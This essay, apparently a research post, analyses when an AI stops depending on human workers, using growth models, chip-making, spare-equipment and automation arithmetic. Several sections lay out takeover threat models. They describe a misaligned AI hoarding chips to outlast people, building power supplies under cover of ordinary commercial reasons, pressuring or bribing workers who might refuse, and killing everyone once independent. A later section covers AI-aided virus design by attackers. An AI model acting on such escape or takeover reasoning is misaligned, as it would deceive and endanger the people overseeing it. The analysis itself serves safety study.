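The growth models make it look easy to run an economy with few people because they assume that any worker can do any human task. In the 99% automated economy with σ = 0.5 and plenty of capital, 100,000 people could produce what a billion would produce without machines. Suppose those people are split evenly among 100 equally important specialities. If 9,000 of them leave and the others can fill the gaps, output falls by 9%. If nobody can change speciality, output falls by 47% when the 9,000 come equally from just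 ten specialities, and to zero when one speciality loses all its people, even though 99,000 people are still at work.

Chip making may depend on experience that nobody has written down. TSMC and Samsung both use ASML's machines and spend similar amounts on research, yet dnhkng reports that at least 80% of TSMC's chips worked in one recent generation, compared with under 50% of Samsung's. dnhkng attributes the gap to this experience, and says that engineers for TSMC's Arizona factory need 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan. An AI that seized the factories by force would lose this knowledge, because watching an expert doesn't reveal why a batch of chips "feels wrong".

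The comparison also gives a reason to doubt that expertise is a hard limit, because Samsung still makes chips. An AI that could make only half as many working chips would grow more slowly but could still grow. However, Samsung has its own experienced engineers, so its results don't show what would happen in a factory with none.

The argument about lost knowledge also applies mainly when an AI uses force. People who were paid as usual, or who didn't know that an AI was in charge, would have no reason to withhold what they know. In the models, workers at a bottleneck are well paid, receiving 75% of income in the 99% automated economy once its growth has stopped. That result relies on firms competing to hire them, and an AI that controlled every employer could pay them much less.

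If an AI could keep people working in any of these ways, its dependence on them would end more gradually than in the models. The restraint on the AI would weaken as the group it needed became small enough to control, perhaps years before machines could replace the last member. The need for specialists would slow this, because the AI would have to keep somebody in every speciality.

### Running on existing equipment

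In the models, output is zero as soon as nobody works. But an AI runs on existing equipment, and a data centre doesn't stop the moment its last technician dies.

An AI could make its chips last longer than the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives them by keeping most of them switched off as spares. Suppose it has a million chips of evenly spread ages, each lasting six years. They have three years left on average, or three million chip-years in total. If the AI runs them all, the last one fails after six years. If it runs only 100,000 at a time and the spares don't age in storage, the supply lasts 30 years.

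The AI could use that time to automate what people used to do. Suppose it starts with 100 robots and needs 10 million to run mines, power stations and chip factories. That takes 17 doublings. If the robots can double their number every year, they reach 10 million well within the 30 years, but if each doubling takes two years, they get there about four years too late.

An AI therefore stops depending on people once machines could, if people disappeared, take over every task before any essential supply ran out. This point comes before machines are doing every task, and the longer the AI's equipment lasts, the earlier it comes.

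Electricity is the obvious difficulty. In online debates about such a scenario, one side argues that power stations would break down within weeks or months without maintenance, so the chips would have no power, however long they lasted. The other side imagines an AI that runs on a single chip and a solar panel and uses two remote-controlled robots to collect more chips, panels and parts from the abandoned world. This AI would not need the grid, at least at first.

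An AI could run without people only until its first essential supply ran out. If it had enough chips for 30 years, cooling pumps for five years and fuel for a month, it could run for a month. To run for longer, it would have to collect spare parts and build its own power supply beforehand. People might notice that, but data centre companies have ordinary commercial reasons to do both, so it would be weak evidence of a hostile plan.

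### Tasks that nobody has listed

Jones and Tonetti measured β by asking ChatGPT for lists of tasks. Such lists can't include work that nobody has described, and people may do a lot of it. In dnhkng's example, one machine in a chip factory runs slightly hotter than it should, and the morning shift adjusts a setting to make up for it. A robot that followed the manual would not make that adjustment, so the factory would look fully automated while still depending on the morning shift.

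When tasks are essential, overlooking even a few human steps matters. Suppose machines appear to do 10,000 tasks alone, and each task has an independent one in 10,000 chance of including an unnoticed step that a person performs. The chance that none of them includes such a step is about 37%. With 100,000 tasks, it is about one in 22,000.

Testing would reveal some of these steps, but slowly. If a task comes up at random once every 20 years on average, a one-year trial without people has only a 5% chance of including it. Running the trial at 100 similar sites raises the chance to more than 99%, as long as the task comes up separately at each site. Adding sites wouldn't help with events that hit every site at once, such as the geomagnetic storms that Cotra mentions.

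People might ask an AI to test whether it could survive without them, for example by designing machines that can build copies of themselves. An AI Impacts article describes this as an obviously dangerous request.

Undiscovered tasks would matter less if machines could learn them by trial and error, as Cotra thinks they may. An undiscovered task would then delay the AI instead of stopping it permanently, provided its supplies lasted long enough. Lee is more doubtful. About ten years ago, Waymo's driverless car software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

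Hidden tasks mean an AI becomes independent later than it seems to. This protects people if the AI is cautious, because it would wait longer to be sure. But its dependence wouldn't restrain an AI that wrongly believed it was independent. It could kill everyone and then fail, a worse outcome for both sides than anything the growth models describe.

### Whether the last tasks fall together

The growth models don't predict when machines will take over the last tasks. They assume either a steady rate of automation or a curve for how hard the remaining tasks are, and nobody has measured the part of that curve that covers the hardest tasks.

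Whether machines learn the remaining tasks separately or all at once affects both when automation is complete and how much warning people get. Suppose people have ten tasks left, and machines will learn each of them at a random time in the next 20 years. If the dates are unrelated, machines learn the last task after about 18 years on average, and people can see the number shrinking. If a single invention, such as a capable general-purpose robot, takes over all ten at once, the average wait is ten years, but the takeover could happen next year with no gradual decline beforehand.

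Cotra and Lee disagree about which of these is more likely. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of the remaining tasks together. Lee expects companies to keep using specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, while a person carries the parts or repairs the machine. Production could then grow enormously while still depending on people. He therefore treats the number of humanoid robots as an early sign. If it stays low while other kinds of robots improve quickly, people will probably remain essential.

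Lee also mentions a way around the hardest tasks. If robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. The last task left to automate would then disappear without any robot learning to do it.

Even a capable robot would take years to spread. Suppose factories build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year. The total number built would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. But if each robot lasted only a week, close to an example of Lee's, keeping 100 million of them at work would take 5.2 billion new ones a year. Production wouldn't reach that level until the twentieth year.

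Buildings and power stations could cause a similar delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates what AI software could do from what the infrastructure can run. Suppose the computing power that the best software needs doubles every six months, while infrastructure capacity doubles every two years. If infrastructure starts with eight times the capacity needed, the software will need all of it after two years, or after eight months if it starts with twice the capacity. After that, the speed of construction limits progress, however quickly the software improves.

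As of October 2026, machines have taken over much more of AI research than of physical production. Clark (2026) reported in *Automating AI Research* in May that AI systems write much of the code in AI research and increasingly test and check it too. The length of the tasks they could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, had grown from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours. In January, though, Cotra wrote that AI agents still succeeded less often than people on open-ended long-term projects. Jones said in June that AI could already do everything the best software engineers can do on a computer, or would be able to within five years. Cotra estimated that factories were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and called them not very useful. Jones said that car factories still need people to thread wiring through vehicles. Nobody appears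 to have published a count of how many of the tasks behind AI, from mining to chip making, still need people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of workers, which suggests that AI still depends on people almost completely.

### When people refuse

People in the growth models work at the going wage and never strike, bargain together or sabotage machines. Real people could use an AI's dependence on them as leverage against it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* notes that governments can restrict exports of advanced processors, chip-making equipment and design software, and that companies can refuse to serve particular customers.

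Refusal is powerful when tasks are complements. Take an economy with σ = 0.5 and 100 equally important tasks, all done in equal amounts:

| Change to one task | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Supply becomes unlimited | +1% |
| Supply falls to a tenth | −8% |
| Supply falls to a thousandth | −91% |
| Supply stops | −100% |

A small group at one essential step can therefore stop everything, whether that step is one of a hundred that people perform or the last one. In this respect, the end of dependence would be even sharper than the growth models suggest, because people would lose both their place in production and their last means of stopping it.

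The people at the essential step have less power in practice, because they have to realise that they are dealing with a misaligned AI and agree on what to do about it. Stopping the supply of chips or electricity may also hurt them, especially if hospitals, banks and armies rely on AI by then. A small group is easier to replace, bribe or threaten than a large one. The possibility of refusal also gives companies, and an AI, a reason to automate that step sooner. All of this would end the AI's dependence on people sooner, so a threat to refuse is most useful while many people can still make it.

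### Why weak links may bring harm sooner

Anyone who wants to harm people can exploit the same asymmetry. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". Machines have to take over nearly every link in the chain to deliver most of the benefits, while someone may only have to break one link to do great damage. In his example, a criminal could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory with an AI that is better than any person at software engineering.

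His own calculations show this asymmetry. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that in one of them, output rises by only 19% when AI replaces all mental work, which is worth half of the economy's inputs. In his working paper with Tonetti, output falls by 68% when just 1% of the economy becomes a tenth as productive. Both figures fit σ = 0.2. With a higher σ, the gain would be larger and the loss smaller.

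In an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school in June, Jones described how this changed his mind. The simulations had at first reassured him because they seemed to give people 20 or 30 years to prepare, including for the dangers if weak links delayed those too. Then he realised that a chain with 20 links fails as soon as one breaks. He said he was probably more worried than a year earlier, partly because Anthropic's model Mythos already seemed able to hack computers as well as the best people.

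An AI doesn't have to be self-sufficient to cause catastrophic harm. A terrorist who uses an AI to design a virus isn't restrained by the AI's need for power station workers. A misaligned AI with long-term goals has more reason to hold back, because an attack on the electricity grid would also cut off its own data centres. Dependence on people is therefore a reason to expect such an AI to delay killing everyone, but it offers little protection against misuse or an AI that doesn't plan ahead.

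The argument has a weakness because an attack is also a chain of steps. Somebody has to design a virus, make it, check that it works and release it, and Jones accepts that this might require a laboratory. If AI can do only the design, the attacker still needs another way to do the remaining steps. Weak links therefore give more protection against attacks that need physical work than against hacking, where software can do most of the steps.

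Jones answers that an attacker could have an AI design a hundred viruses and let most of them fail. If each had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87%. But the failures may not be independent, because an attacker who lacked the laboratory skill needed to make any of the viruses would fail with all hundred.

Backups also make a chain harder to break. If each of 20 links has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 18%. With an equally reliable backup for every link, that chance drops to 0.2%, unless one attack can disable both a link and its backup. In an AI's supply chain, a stock of spare lithography machines, or a second company able to make them, would leave ASML's engineers with much less power to stop the AI.
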